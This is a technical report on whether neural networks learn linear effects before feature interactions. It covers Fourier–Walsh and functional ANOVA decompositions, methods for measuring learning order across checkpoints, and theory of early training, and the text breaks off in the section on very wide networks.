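# Do neural networks learn simple linear effects before feature interactions during training, and how can this be tested?

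## What linear effects, interactions and learning order mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns inputs such as pixels or words into an output such as a label. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Since the late 2010s, researchers have reported that networks tend to learn what each input predicts on its own before they learn what several inputs predict jointly. If so, a network that estimates house prices would learn that floor area raises the price before it learns that a parking space adds more in a city centre than in a village.

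Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) claimed in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* that, in natural settings, a network's early gains come almost entirely from learning something that correlates with a linear classifier, a model that only adds up weighted inputs. They hoped this would help explain why very large networks do well on new data when they could memorise their training data instead. The order of learning also matters for shortcuts, or misleading cues. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) point out that Just Train Twice, a popular method for reducing a network's reliance on such cues, is based on the assumption that networks learn them faster than the real signal.

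The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same, but computes the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

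Initialisation is the choice of starting weights, usually random draws, and it can still affect a network after training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained the same image classifier many times with starting weights of different scales. Under SGD with small steps and batches of 128 images, accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although the network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale.

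A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment of training. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes models as snapshots of processes that evolve over time, and a series of checkpoints lets a researcher look at the process. Two networks can compute the same function but have learned its parts in a different order, so a researcher cannot determine learning order from the finished model alone.

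### Splitting a function into effects

Suppose that every input takes the value +1 or −1. Any function of n such inputs is then a sum of products:

f(x) = sum over S of c_S · (product of x_i for i in S)

S runs over all 2^n subsets of the inputs, including the empty one, and each c_S is a number. With three inputs there are eight terms: a constant, three single inputs, three pairs and one triple. This sum is called the Fourier–Walsh expansion. When all 2^n input patterns are equally likely, the products are uncorrelated with each other, and c_S is the average of f(x) times the product of the inputs in S. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) sets this out.

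The terms with a single input are the linear effects, and the terms that multiply two or more inputs are the interactions. The number of inputs in a product is its interaction order. A main effect is any effect that depends on one input alone, and it can be curved. If each input is either plus or minus one, main effects and linear effects are the same, because a straight line passes through any two points.

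Suppose the target is x1 + x2·x3, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The product x2·x3 is +1 when the two inputs agree and −1 when they differ, which is exclusive-or (XOR) up to sign. Knowing x2 or x3 alone gives no information about the product. Because the two terms are uncorrelated, the variance of the target is the sum of their squared coefficients, 1 + 1 = 2. The linear term x1 contributes half of this variance, which is the most any linear model can explain.

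To define learning order, we expand f_t, the network's function after t training steps, in the same products. The half-time of an effect is the training step at which its coefficient reaches half its final size. If the half-time is step 300 for x1 and step 2,000 for x2·x3, the network learned the linear effect before the interaction. The next section explains how to estimate the coefficients.

Continuous, categorical or unbalanced inputs need a more general definition, and functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA) supplies one. For independent inputs it works by conditional averages:

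- The constant is the overall mean of f.
- The main effect of x_i is the mean of f given x_i, minus the constant.
- The interaction of x_i and x_j is the mean of f given both, minus their two main effects and the constant.

Components for three or more inputs are defined the same way, by subtracting everything that smaller groups already explain. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) note in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* that for independent, balanced binary inputs, each component is exactly the matching term of the product expansion. For continuous inputs, main effects and linear effects can differ. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, for example, x² is a main effect with no linear part.

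AND and OR both contain linear effects, even though intuition suggests they are simply interactions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that each is an XOR term plus two main effects, and that the XOR terms differ only in sign. With balanced inputs, the main effects account for two thirds of the variance of AND. An experimenter who plants an AND as "the interaction" has therefore planted mostly linear effects, and seeing a network learn those effects early provides no evidence about interactions.

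### Why the split depends on the data

Now let x2 and x3 each have mean 0.5, so that each is +1 three times out of four, and keep them independent. Their product has mean 0.25 and variance 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375. Rewriting it around the means gives

x2·x3 = 0.25 + 0.5(x2 − 0.5) + 0.5(x3 − 0.5) + (x2 − 0.5)(x3 − 0.5)

Each centred input has variance 0.75. The two linear terms contribute 0.25 × 0.75 each, or 0.375 together, and the last term contributes 0.75² = 0.5625. So 40% of the variance of x2·x3 is linear. If x1 stays balanced, the linear share of the variance of the whole target, x1 + x2·x3, rises from 50% to 71%, although the formula is unchanged.

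When both inputs have mean m, the linear share of their product is 2m²/(1 + m²), which is 12% at m = 0.25 and 72% at m = 0.75. Abbe and colleagues use the limiting case of a fixed input. They train on data in which x2 is always 1, so the term x2·x3 in their target becomes x3.

*Boolean Functions with Biased Inputs* (2019) gives the general method for independent binary inputs, which is to subtract each input's mean and divide by its standard deviation before forming the products. *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) notes that the same function has a different expansion under a different input distribution. This matters when measuring learning order. Suppose a network has so far learned only the linear part of the product, 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3. Its output still has a correlation of 0.63 with x2·x3, so a researcher who tracks the raw product would conclude that the network has learned much of the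 interaction when it has learned none of it.

Coding matters as well. Replace each x by 2b − 1, where b is 0 or 1, and the target x1 + x2·x3 turns into

2·b1 − 2·b2 − 2·b3 + 4·b2·b3

Writing the function in 0/1 form adds linear coefficients on b2 and b3, so the raw coefficients depend on how the inputs are coded. With balanced inputs, functional ANOVA still returns one linear effect and one interaction of equal strength, because it uses averages of the function, which don't depend on the coding.

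One-hot coding replaces a categorical input with one 0/1 indicator per value, so three colours become three bits, exactly one of which is 1. Only three of the eight bit patterns ever occur, but an expansion over all eight includes impossible combinations such as "red and blue at once". Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* that this produces fictitious interactions among the indicators, and they derive a decomposition that treats each categorical input as one variable.

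Dependent inputs make it harder to divide variance between linear effects and interactions. Functional ANOVA still applies if each component is required to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs, but components on different inputs may now correlate with each other. Let x2 and x3 be balanced and independent, and let x1 equal x2·x3 in 90% of examples. The target still decomposes into x1 plus x2·x3, each with variance 1, but its total variance is 3.6 because the covariance between the two terms adds 1.6. A linear model that uses x1 alone now explains 90% of the target's variance. In such data, "the share of variance that is linear" could refer to the variance of the linear component or the variance that the best linear fit explains, so researchers have to specify which they mean.

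### Three claims about growing complexity, and a fourth

The claim that networks learn simple things first is ambiguous because, as Das and colleagues remark, the literature uses several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. Three of them are easy to confuse when discussing learning order.

One claim, which is the one this report examines, is that terms of low interaction order appear in the network's function f_t before terms of high order. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) defines simplicity bias on binary inputs this way, as a preference for the lower-degree terms of the Fourier–Walsh expansion.

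Another claim, known as distributional simplicity bias, is about the order in which networks learn the statistics of their training data. Means are first-order statistics, covariances are second-order, and averages that involve three or more inputs at a time are higher-order. According to Biderman and colleagues' summary of the findings, networks trained with SGD first use differences between the class means, then covariances, and only later higher-order statistics. (The section on image classifiers covers the evidence.) For the label x2·x3 on balanced inputs, the order of the interaction matches the order of the statistic. Both classes have the same means and differ only in the covariance of x2 and x3, so the network needs a second-order statistic to learn this second-order interaction.

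The parallel does not always hold, though. Linear regression uses the covariances among its inputs to set its weights, but the function it learns contains no interactions. Similarly, if two classes have the same mean on one continuous input but differ in spread, a classifier has to use the variance, a second-order statistic, and it learns a curved main effect. Even so, writers sometimes cite evidence for one claim to support the other. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says that deep transformers typically learn "low-order interactions first", and one of the two works it cites for this is *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), which is about the statistics of the data.

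Simplicity can also be measured by the number of hidden units, the intermediate elements that each respond to some combination of the inputs. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) call a function simple if a network can express it with few hidden units, and they claim that training puts more units to use in stages. Their results show that this measure is very different from interaction order. A linear network, in which the units only add and scale, learns solutions of increasing rank, meaning that it passes on more and more independent combinations of its inputs, but its function remains a weighted sum with no interactions.

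Even a network with one hidden unit can contain an interaction as large as each of its linear effects. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is x2 + x3 and each input is either −1 or 1, the output equals ½(1 + x2 + x3 + x2·x3), where the interaction x2·x3 has the same coefficient as x2 and x3.

Spectral bias is a separate tendency of networks to fit low frequencies, the slow, smooth variations of a function, before high ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, using 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*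 (2019) reports that the time to learn a component of frequency k scales as k², so doubling the frequency quadruples the time.

The sine waves in the experiment of Rahaman and colleagues are all functions of one input, so the order they found is among main effects and doesn't show whether networks learn main effects before interactions. With two inputs, spectral bias can predict that a network learns an interaction before a main effect. For example, if z1 and z2 are uniform over a full period, sin(z1 + z2) is a pure interaction of low frequency, while sin(50·z1) is a main effect of high frequency. Abbe and colleagues treat low degree as the counterpart of low frequency for functions of binary inputs. The analogy is fair, but evidence that networks learn low-frequency functions first is not evidence that they learn low-degree functions first, or vice versa.

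Biderman and colleagues likewise treat spectral bias and distributional simplicity bias as separate findings, neither a straightforward generalisation of the other. They also raise the possibility that networks are only biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often in the training data. This would undercut both findings, because nature, or the way people collect data, may favour patterns that low-order statistics and low frequencies describe well.

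### The strong claim and the weak claim

Because of that possibility, the question has to take the strength of each effect into account. For the target a·x1 + x2·x3 on balanced, independent inputs, the linear effect accounts for a²/(1 + a²) of the variance, which is half at a = 1, about 1% at a = 0.1 and 90% at a = 3. Under the strong claim, x1 reaches its half-time before x2·x3 at every non-zero a, while the weak claim covers only a = 1, where the two effects are equally strong.

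A single solid counterexample at small a refutes the strong claim but not the weak one. At a = 3, linear-first learning is only weak evidence for either claim, because a learner that merely picks up strong effects sooner would behave the same way. Researchers cannot control a in natural datasets.

Researchers rarely specify in their papers which of the two claims they mean. Nakkiran and colleagues discuss natural settings and do not hold strengths equal. They also caution that a linear classifier may account for nearly all of a network's early performance while the network's decision boundary, the surface where its answer flips, is very complex, a caveat that later retellings tend to need. Abbe and colleagues hypothesise that networks learn low-degree terms first, with no condition on the coefficients. This reads as a form of the strong claim, although the four terms in their worked example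 are all the same size. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove a case in which SGD learns a linear cue that matches most labels before an XOR interaction that matches all of them, an order that only the strong claim predicts.

Whether linear effects and interactions have equal strength depends on whether the linear effects are measured together or one at a time. If ten inputs each contribute 5% of the variance through a linear effect and one product contributes the other half, the linear effects together are as strong as the interaction, but the interaction is ten times as strong as any one of them. A network that learned the product before any of the ten linear effects would contradict the weak claim if they are measured together, but would not be evidence against it if they are measured one at a time.

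## How learning order is measured across checkpoints

To find out when a network learned an effect, a researcher saves checkpoints during training, measures the effect in each one on the same inputs, and compares the resulting curves. Some measurement methods require a list of candidate interactions, others require only the network's outputs, and one requires only its weights. Their errors also differ, and several overstate interactions more than linear effects, which distorts the apparent learning order.

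### Projecting the output onto chosen products

The most direct method applies the definition of c_S to the network instead of the target. For each product of interest, the researcher runs the checkpoint on M random inputs and computes

ĉ_S(t) = (1/M) · sum over m of f_t(x_m) · (product of the inputs in S for example m)

This gives one signed number per product. Using the labels instead of the outputs in the same average estimates the target's coefficients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a learning algorithm that estimates this label average for every product up to some degree and predicts with the sign of the resulting polynomial.

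With few binary inputs, researchers can compute every coefficient instead of sampling. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, trained five-layer networks on functions of 10 binary inputs and computed all 1,024 coefficients after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Each target function contained five products, one of each order from 1 to 5, with equal coefficients, and the training set had 200 examples. Averaged over 125 runs, the networks learned the low-order products earlier and failed to learn the high-order ones. They also learned low-order products that were not in the target, which researchers would have missed by tracking only the five target products.

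The number of coefficients doubles with every added input. Gorji and colleagues call the exact computation intractable above 20 inputs, but they wanted to repeat it at every training step. Computing the coefficients once per checkpoint takes less work, but with 30 inputs each checkpoint still requires more than a billion evaluations.

Estimating the coefficients from M sampled inputs takes less computation but adds noise. The standard error of ĉ_S is √((mean of f_t² − c_S²)/M). Once a network has fully learned x1 + x2·x3, the mean of f_t² is 2, so with M = 10,000 the standard error is about 0.014 for any product that the network does not use. This error is too small to matter for a single coefficient, but the errors can add up in a sum over thousands of coefficients.

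Suppose the data also contain 97 irrelevant inputs, making 100 in total. There are then 4,950 pairs, and the squared error in each pair's estimated coefficient adds about 0.0002 to the estimated variance from pairwise interactions, so the estimate is 1.99 when the true value is 1. The 161,700 triples contribute about 32 when the true value is 0, while the estimate for the 100 linear terms is almost correct at 1.02. The network therefore appears to have many high-order interactions that it does not contain. A simple remedy is to estimate each coefficient on two independent batches and multiply the two estimates, because the product averages to c_S² without the added error. With two batches of 10,000, the pairwise total is then right to within about 0.02.

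If there are too many products to list, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm can search for those with large coefficients. It groups the products by which inputs they contain, estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each group, drops groups where that sum is too small and splits the rest further. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) uses it to find the dominant coefficients of a neural encoder with many inputs. The algorithm returns a short list of products whose coefficients exceed a chosen threshold γ in magnitude. The list is short because the squared coefficients sum to the mean of f_t². If that mean is 2 and γ is 0.1, at most 200 products qualify. But an interaction that grows smoothly will seem to appear suddenly when it passes γ, and many small interactions can stay below γ throughout training.

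### Variance shares by interaction order

*An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) defines the weight of a function at degree k as the sum of its squared coefficients over all products of k inputs. Dividing this by the variance of the output gives the share of order k. Here are three checkpoints of a hypothetical network that is learning x1 + x2·x3 on balanced, independent inputs:

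| Checkpoint | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2·x3 | Linear share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 84% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 55% |

At the first checkpoint, for example, the linear share is 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.25/0.26. Both coefficients are 1 in the target, so the middle columns also show what fraction of each effect the network has learned. The linear share falls throughout, although the network never loses any of the linear effect, which grows from 50% to 100% of its final size. The share also exaggerates the early gap because it squares the coefficients. At checkpoint 1, the network has learned five times as much of the linear effect as of the interaction, but the variance ratio is 25 to 1.

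A high linear share early in training is evidence of linear-first learning only if the target's own linear share is lower. If the target is 3·x1 + x2·x3 and a network learns both effects at the same pace, its linear share is 90% throughout training. Shares also don't measure whether the network has learned the right terms. The false low-order products in Gorji and colleagues' experiment would count towards the low-order share, as would a correct product with the wrong sign.

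For continuous inputs, Sobol indices do the same job. They divide the variance of a function among its functional ANOVA components. The first-order index of an input is the share that comes from its main effect, and its total index is the share from all components that involve it. To estimate them, a researcher draws pairs of independent random inputs A and B, and for each pair builds a hybrid C that copies B except for input i, which it takes from A. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) gives the usual formulas, with sums over all pairs:

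first-order index of i = 2 · sum of f(A)·(f(C) − f(B)) / sum of (f(A) − f(B))²

total index of i = sum of (f(C) − f(B))² / sum of (f(A) − f(B))²

When the network has fully learned x1 + x2·x3, the first-order and total indices of x1 are both 0.5. x2 and x3 each have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5, because they act only through their interaction. The first-order indices sum to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the interaction. The total indices sum to 1.5, because those of x2 and x3 both include the interaction.

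With D inputs and M samples, computing the first-order and total indices takes M(D + 2) evaluations of the network, and adding every pairwise index raises this to M(2D + 2), according to *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022). For 100 inputs and 10,000 samples, that is about one million evaluations per checkpoint without the pairwise indices and two million with them. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) shows how to estimate the total variance from all pairwise interactions directly, also with 2D + 2 evaluations per sample. This suits studies of learning order because it avoids summing thousands of noisy estimates that have each been squared separately.

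Small first-order indices are hard to estimate when the average output is far from zero. Owen (2012), in *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices*, discusses a three-input test function with a mean of 27, in which one main effect accounts for 4.8% of the variance. In an earlier experiment with 256,000 samples, the original estimator returned 2.239 times the true value, while versions that subtract some form of the mean returned between 0.975 and 1.104 times. Owen's own estimator, which uses a third random input for centring, was 4,256 times as efficient on this index as a common alternative. The gain depends heavily on the function. On a product function with a smaller mean, Owen's estimator was about 5.5 times as efficient for effects of 1% and slightly less efficient for effects of 16.5%. Most effects are small at early checkpoints, so researchers should at least subtract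 the mean output before estimating the indices.

Sobol estimates assume that the inputs are independent. Copying a pixel or patch from one photograph into another may produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the index then partly measures how the network behaves on such images.

### Linear and additive surrogates

Researchers can also fit a simpler model to the outputs f_t(x) of each checkpoint. For a linear surrogate, they choose the intercept a and the weights b_i that minimise the average of (f_t(x) − a − sum of b_i·x_i)², then report R², the share of the output variance that the surrogate explains. An additive surrogate replaces each b_i·x_i with a flexible curve g_i(x_i). The difference between the two R² values measures curved main effects, and the variance that the additive surrogate leaves unexplained comes from interactions or poor fit.

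Surrogates need no list of products and work with any inputs, but researchers have to test the fit on new examples. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so a linear surrogate fitted to 10,000 such images will explain about 31% of the variance in the outputs for those images even when the outputs have no linear relation to the pixels.

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, separated more than two orders of effect by fitting boosted decision trees of increasing depth. A tree of depth k can use at most k inputs along any path, so trees of depth 1 capture main effects. Trees of depth 2 are then fit to what remains and capture pairwise interactions, and each further depth captures the next order. They tested the method on networks trained to compute a pure product of one, two or three of five inputs. With only 100 samples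 for the trees, the shallow trees underfitted and the method overestimated high-order interactions. It was more accurate with 1,000 and 10,000 samples, and it never overestimated low-order effects. Underfitting therefore biases the method against finding that networks learn simple effects first.

Lengerich and colleagues also applied the method over the course of training and concluded that networks tend to learn simple functions earlier. They describe one of their targets, sin(x0)·cos(x1) with inputs uniform between −1 and 1, as having only pairwise effects. But cos(x1) has a mean of 0.84 on that range, so under functional ANOVA a main effect of x0 accounts for 97% of the target's variance. A network fitting this target would therefore show a large main effect early in training whether or not it tends to learn simple functions first. The training curves are better evidence about spurious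 high-order interactions, which the networks accumulated when they overfitted.

### Why a high linear fit does not show that a network is linear

The linear surrogate describes the network's outputs on a particular set of inputs. Even on those inputs, it can reach an R² of 99% when the network has an interaction with a coefficient a tenth as large as the linear one. In the worked example, the surrogate explains 84% of the variance at checkpoint 2, when the network has already learned 40% of the interaction.

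Correlated inputs make the problem worse. Take the earlier data, in which x1 equals x2·x3 in 90% of examples, and suppose that a network computes x2·x3 and ignores x1. Its function contains no linear effect, yet a linear surrogate that uses x1 explains 64% of its variance and matches its sign in 90% of examples. To tell whether a network uses x1 or x2·x3, a researcher has to evaluate it on inputs where the two disagree, or draw all the inputs independently.

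The network can also be far from linear where there are no data. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a three-layer network on points spread along essentially one dimension, with labels from a linear classifier and 10% label noise. After a few hundred steps, a linear classifier explained the network's predictions well, but the network's decision boundary was very non-linear outside the training set. Their claim about early training is also about predictions, because they measure how much of the mutual information between the network's predictions and the labels a linear classifier accounts for.

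### The H statistic and second differences

Sometimes the question is whether two particular inputs interact. Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced a statistic for this in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It uses partial dependence: F_j(x_j) is the model's average output when input j is fixed at x_j and the other inputs take their values from the data, and F_jk does the same with two inputs fixed. After centring each function at zero, the statistic is

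H²_jk = sum of [F_jk − F_j − F_k]² / sum of F_jk²

with both sums over the N data points. It is 0 if the two inputs don't interact. The method works on any model, but a direct calculation takes N² evaluations for each partial dependence function. With 500 points, that is 750,000 evaluations for one pair at one checkpoint.

Standard H² is a poor measure of learning over time. In the worked example, F_2 and F_3 are both zero, so H² for x2 and x3 is 1 at all three checkpoints, even though the interaction's coefficient grows from 0.1 to 0.9. To measure the interaction's importance, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model instead. This gives the interaction's share of the output variance, which is 4%, 16% and 45% at the three checkpoints.

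The H statistic also needs a baseline, because a model fitted to finite data shows some interaction even when the target has none. To get this baseline, Friedman and Popescu fit a model without interactions and add its shuffled errors back to its predictions, creating artificial datasets. They then train the full model on each dataset and recompute H. Applying this to learning order requires retraining the network on such datasets and comparing its H with the original network's at the same checkpoints. Correlated inputs remain a problem, because the model can represent a curved effect of one input as an interaction with other inputs that closely track it.

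Friedman and Popescu define two numeric inputs x_j and x_k as interacting if the square of F's mixed second derivative with respect to them has an average above zero. This definition fails on ReLU networks because, as Rahaman and colleagues note, they are piecewise linear, so the second derivative is zero wherever it exists. For example, the earlier ReLU unit that receives x2 + x3 has an interaction with coefficient ½, but its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except on the line x2 + x3 = 0, where it does not exist.

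A finite difference solves the problem. With the other inputs held fixed, compute

Δ = f(+,+) − f(+,−) − f(−,+) + f(−,−)

where the signs are the values of the two inputs. For the ReLU unit, Δ = 2, and Δ/4 gives the correct coefficient of ½. In a larger network, averaging Δ/4 over the other inputs gives the coefficient of the pair, whereas averaging its square also includes every higher-order interaction that contains the pair. Each pair takes four evaluations per setting of the other inputs. Masking methods for images and text use similar differences, with hidden and visible parts in place of −1 and +1.

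### Reading interactions from the weights

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*, avoid evaluating the network altogether. Inputs can interact only if they reach a common hidden unit, so their method scores a set of inputs at each unit r in the first hidden layer by

z_r · (smallest absolute weight from any input in the set to unit r)

Here z_r measures how strongly the unit can influence the output. It comes from multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding the products. An interaction's score is the sum over units.

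On ten artificial functions, this method ranked true interacting pairs above other pairs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Additive Groves, a much slower method based on regression trees, scored 0.87, and the H statistic as used in the RuleFit program scored 0.76. Tsang and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights towards zero, so these results may not carry over to networks trained without that penalty.

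The scores have several weaknesses as a record of learning. Randomly initialised weights are almost never zero, so every pair has a positive score before training starts. A network may also represent main effects with units that mix several inputs, which produces false interactions. Tsang and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a separate small network for each input, but their method still tends to wrongly report x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3 as a three-way interaction. Later layers can also cancel interactions created by the first layer. For example, one ReLU unit that receives x1 + x2, minus another that receives −x1 − x2, gives exactly x1 + x2, which is linear, but the score for the pair is 2. The method is probably more useful for choosing which pairs to measure by projection than for determining when the network learned them.

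### Half-times instead of fixed thresholds

Once there is a curve for each effect, the researcher needs a rule for deciding which the network learned first. Recording when each coefficient passes the same fixed value favours large effects. Suppose one effect grows as 2·(1 − exp(−t)) and another as 0.5·(1 − exp(−t)), so that at every moment the network has learned the same fraction of each. With a threshold of 0.4, the first effect crosses at t = 0.22, when it is 20% complete, and the second crosses at t = 1.61, when it is 80% complete. If the large effect is linear and the small one is an interaction, the network will appear to learn the linear effect first, even though both effects progressed at the same relative rate.

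An effect's half-time is the time it takes to reach half its own final size. Both effects here have a half-time of t = 0.69, so they tie. In the worked example, x1 reaches half at checkpoint 1, and x2·x3 reaches half about a fifth of the way from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 3, if its coefficient grows evenly between them. Half-times keep differences in final size from biasing the measurement, but a network may still learn an effect faster because it is strong. Only control runs with matched strengths can rule that out.

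*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines learning order by rates instead, so a network is biased towards the components whose remaining error shrinks faster. The two measures agree when error decays exponentially, because a component whose error shrinks at rate λ has a half-time of 0.69/λ. They can disagree when an effect stays near zero for a long time and then appears quickly. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) describes work on learning products of a few inputs hidden among many, in which SGD gradually amplified the solution but no progress was visible until a sudden transition. In that case, the half-time marks when the effect appears in the network's function, which is later than when the weights start changing to produce it.

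"Final size" should mean the coefficient in the target whenever the experimenter knows it. Otherwise, a network that stalls at 0.05 on an interaction of size 1 would get a half-time for passing 0.025, when it should be recorded as never reaching half. Measuring weak effects also requires more inputs. If the target coefficient is 0.05, the halfway mark of 0.025 is less than two standard errors from zero with the 10,000 inputs used above.

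### Logits, probabilities and class labels

A classifier produces unbounded scores called logits, converts them into probabilities, and predicts the class with the highest score. Every method that evaluates the network can be applied to the logits, probabilities or labels, but the results may differ. Suppose the three pairs of coefficients in the table describe the logit of a two-class network, whose label is the sign of the logit. The term in x1 is larger than the term in x2·x3 at every checkpoint, so the label is always x1. Measured on labels, the network is perfectly linear throughout and never appears to learn the interaction, even though the interaction's coefficient in the logit grows to 0.9.

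Conversely, a purely linear logit can produce a label that contains an interaction. If the logit is x1 + x2 + x3, the label is the majority vote of the three inputs, which equals ½(x1 + x2 + x3) − ½·x1·x2·x3, and the three-way interaction accounts for a quarter of its variance. Converting a logit to a probability can also create interactions, because probabilities level off near 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 2 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 gives a probability with linear coefficients of 0.22 and an interaction coefficient of −0.16.

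The choice between predicted labels and probabilities doesn't always matter. Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the linear classifier that best matched a network on one of their image tasks by fitting it to the network's predicted labels, and they report that using its probabilities instead did not affect their results. But they were measuring overall agreement with a linear classifier, which is much less sensitive to this choice than the coefficient of a single interaction.

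Logits are usually better for tracking interactions because they show changes that are too small to flip a label. But under the usual classification loss, they can keep growing after the network classifies every training example correctly, which makes an effect's final size and half-time depend on when training stops. Dividing every coefficient by the standard deviation of the logits at the same checkpoint removes the common growth, but it turns the coefficients back into shares, so the normalised coefficient of x1 in the table falls from 0.98 to 0.74 while the network is still learning x1.

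## Theory of early training and of very wide networks

Two calculations predict that networks learn linear effects before interactions. One covers the first steps of training from small weights, and the other covers all of training, but only in networks so wide that individual weights barely move. Both give explicit rates at which networks learn each kind of effect, so they also predict cases where the order should weaken or reverse.

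### Expanding a small network around zero

Consider a network with one hidden layer and no biases (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum):

f(x) = sum over hidden units of a·σ(w·x)

Each unit has a vector of input weights w and an output weight a. The activation function σ is the curve that the unit applies to its weighted sum w·x. With squared loss, gradient descent changes a unit's weight on input x_i in proportion to

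a · average of (y − f(x))·σ′(w·x)·x_i

where y is the target and σ′ is the slope of σ. If the weights start small, f(x) and w·x are both close to zero, so we can ignore f(x) and expand σ′ around zero. For balanced, independent inputs and a target with mean zero, the update becomes

a · (σ′(0)·c_i + σ″(0)·sum over j of w_j·c_ij + terms with at least two factors of w)

Here c_i and c_ij are the target's coefficients on x_i and x_i·x_j. The first term depends only on what x_i predicts on its own. The term for a pairwise interaction has one extra factor of w, and the term for a three-way interaction has two. For the SiLU activation, x/(1 + exp(−x)), σ′(0) and σ″(0) are both ½, so if the target is x1 + x2·x3 and the weights are about 0.01, the linear effect changes the weight on x1 about 100 times as fast as the interaction changes the weight on x2.

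The first term also moves every unit along the same line, because only the factor a differs between units. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) shows this in a tanh network with small starting weights. Early in training, the units' input weights gather around one direction and its opposite.

If the target is x2·x3 alone, every c_i is zero and the pairwise term is the lowest-order term left. Because that term is proportional to w, small weights grow slowly at first, and the network stays near a saddle for a while (the subject of the next section).

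### Tanh, quadratic activations and ReLU

The activation function's expansion must also contain the matching term. Tanh has σ′(0) = 1 but σ″(0) = 0. A tanh network without biases computes an odd function, one whose output changes sign when all the inputs do, so it can't represent x2·x3. If a unit has a small bias b, the expansion is around b instead of zero, and σ″(b) is about −2b. The interaction term then has two small factors, b and w, so tanh should favour linear effects even more strongly than SiLU.

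The function x·tanh(x) behaves like x² near zero, so σ′(0) = 0. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) uses it as an example of multiplicity 2, meaning that its first non-vanishing term is quadratic. Without biases, this network can't represent linear effects. With them, the bias acts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which makes x1 a product of two inputs like any other. For the target x1 + x2·x3, the early updates are

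- 2a·b for the weight on x1, and 2a·w_1 for the bias
- 2a·w_3 for the weight on x2, and 2a·w_2 for the weight on x3

The two pairs of weights obey the same equations, so the two effects start growing at the same exponential rate, and the random starting weights determine which one leads. This contradicts even the weak claim for ordinary gradient descent with balanced inputs.

ReLU has a kink at zero, so the expansion doesn't apply. Halving a ReLU unit's input weights halves its output without making it any more linear. Its slope is ½ + ½·sign(w·x), and the second term depends on the direction of w but not its length. With three inputs and equal positive weights, x1 contributes a/2 to the update of its own weight, while x2·x3 contributes a/4 to the update of the weight on x2. With 100 inputs and weights of similar size, the interaction's contribution falls to about 0.04a, a twelfth of the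 linear one. So for ReLU, the gap comes from having many inputs, and starting with smaller weights doesn't widen it.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, used a similar expansion to reproduce distributional simplicity bias in a single sigmoid unit that separates points from two rectangles. The class means enter the expansion first. The covariances enter at the next order in the weights and turn the unit towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which corrects the difference in means for the spread within each class. The next new information comes from fourth-order statistics, which enter only at third order in the weights. The boundary is a straight line throughout, so all of this learning refines a linear effect.

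### Learning rates in very wide networks

If a network is very wide and its weights are scaled suitably, training changes each weight so little that the network behaves like its first-order expansion around the starting weights. This is the kernel regime. The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the output at x. It is the dot product of the output's gradients at the two points, taken over all weights, and in this regime it stays fixed. With small steps and unlimited data,

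rate of change of f_t(x) = average over x′ of K(x, x′)·(y(x′) − f_t(x′))

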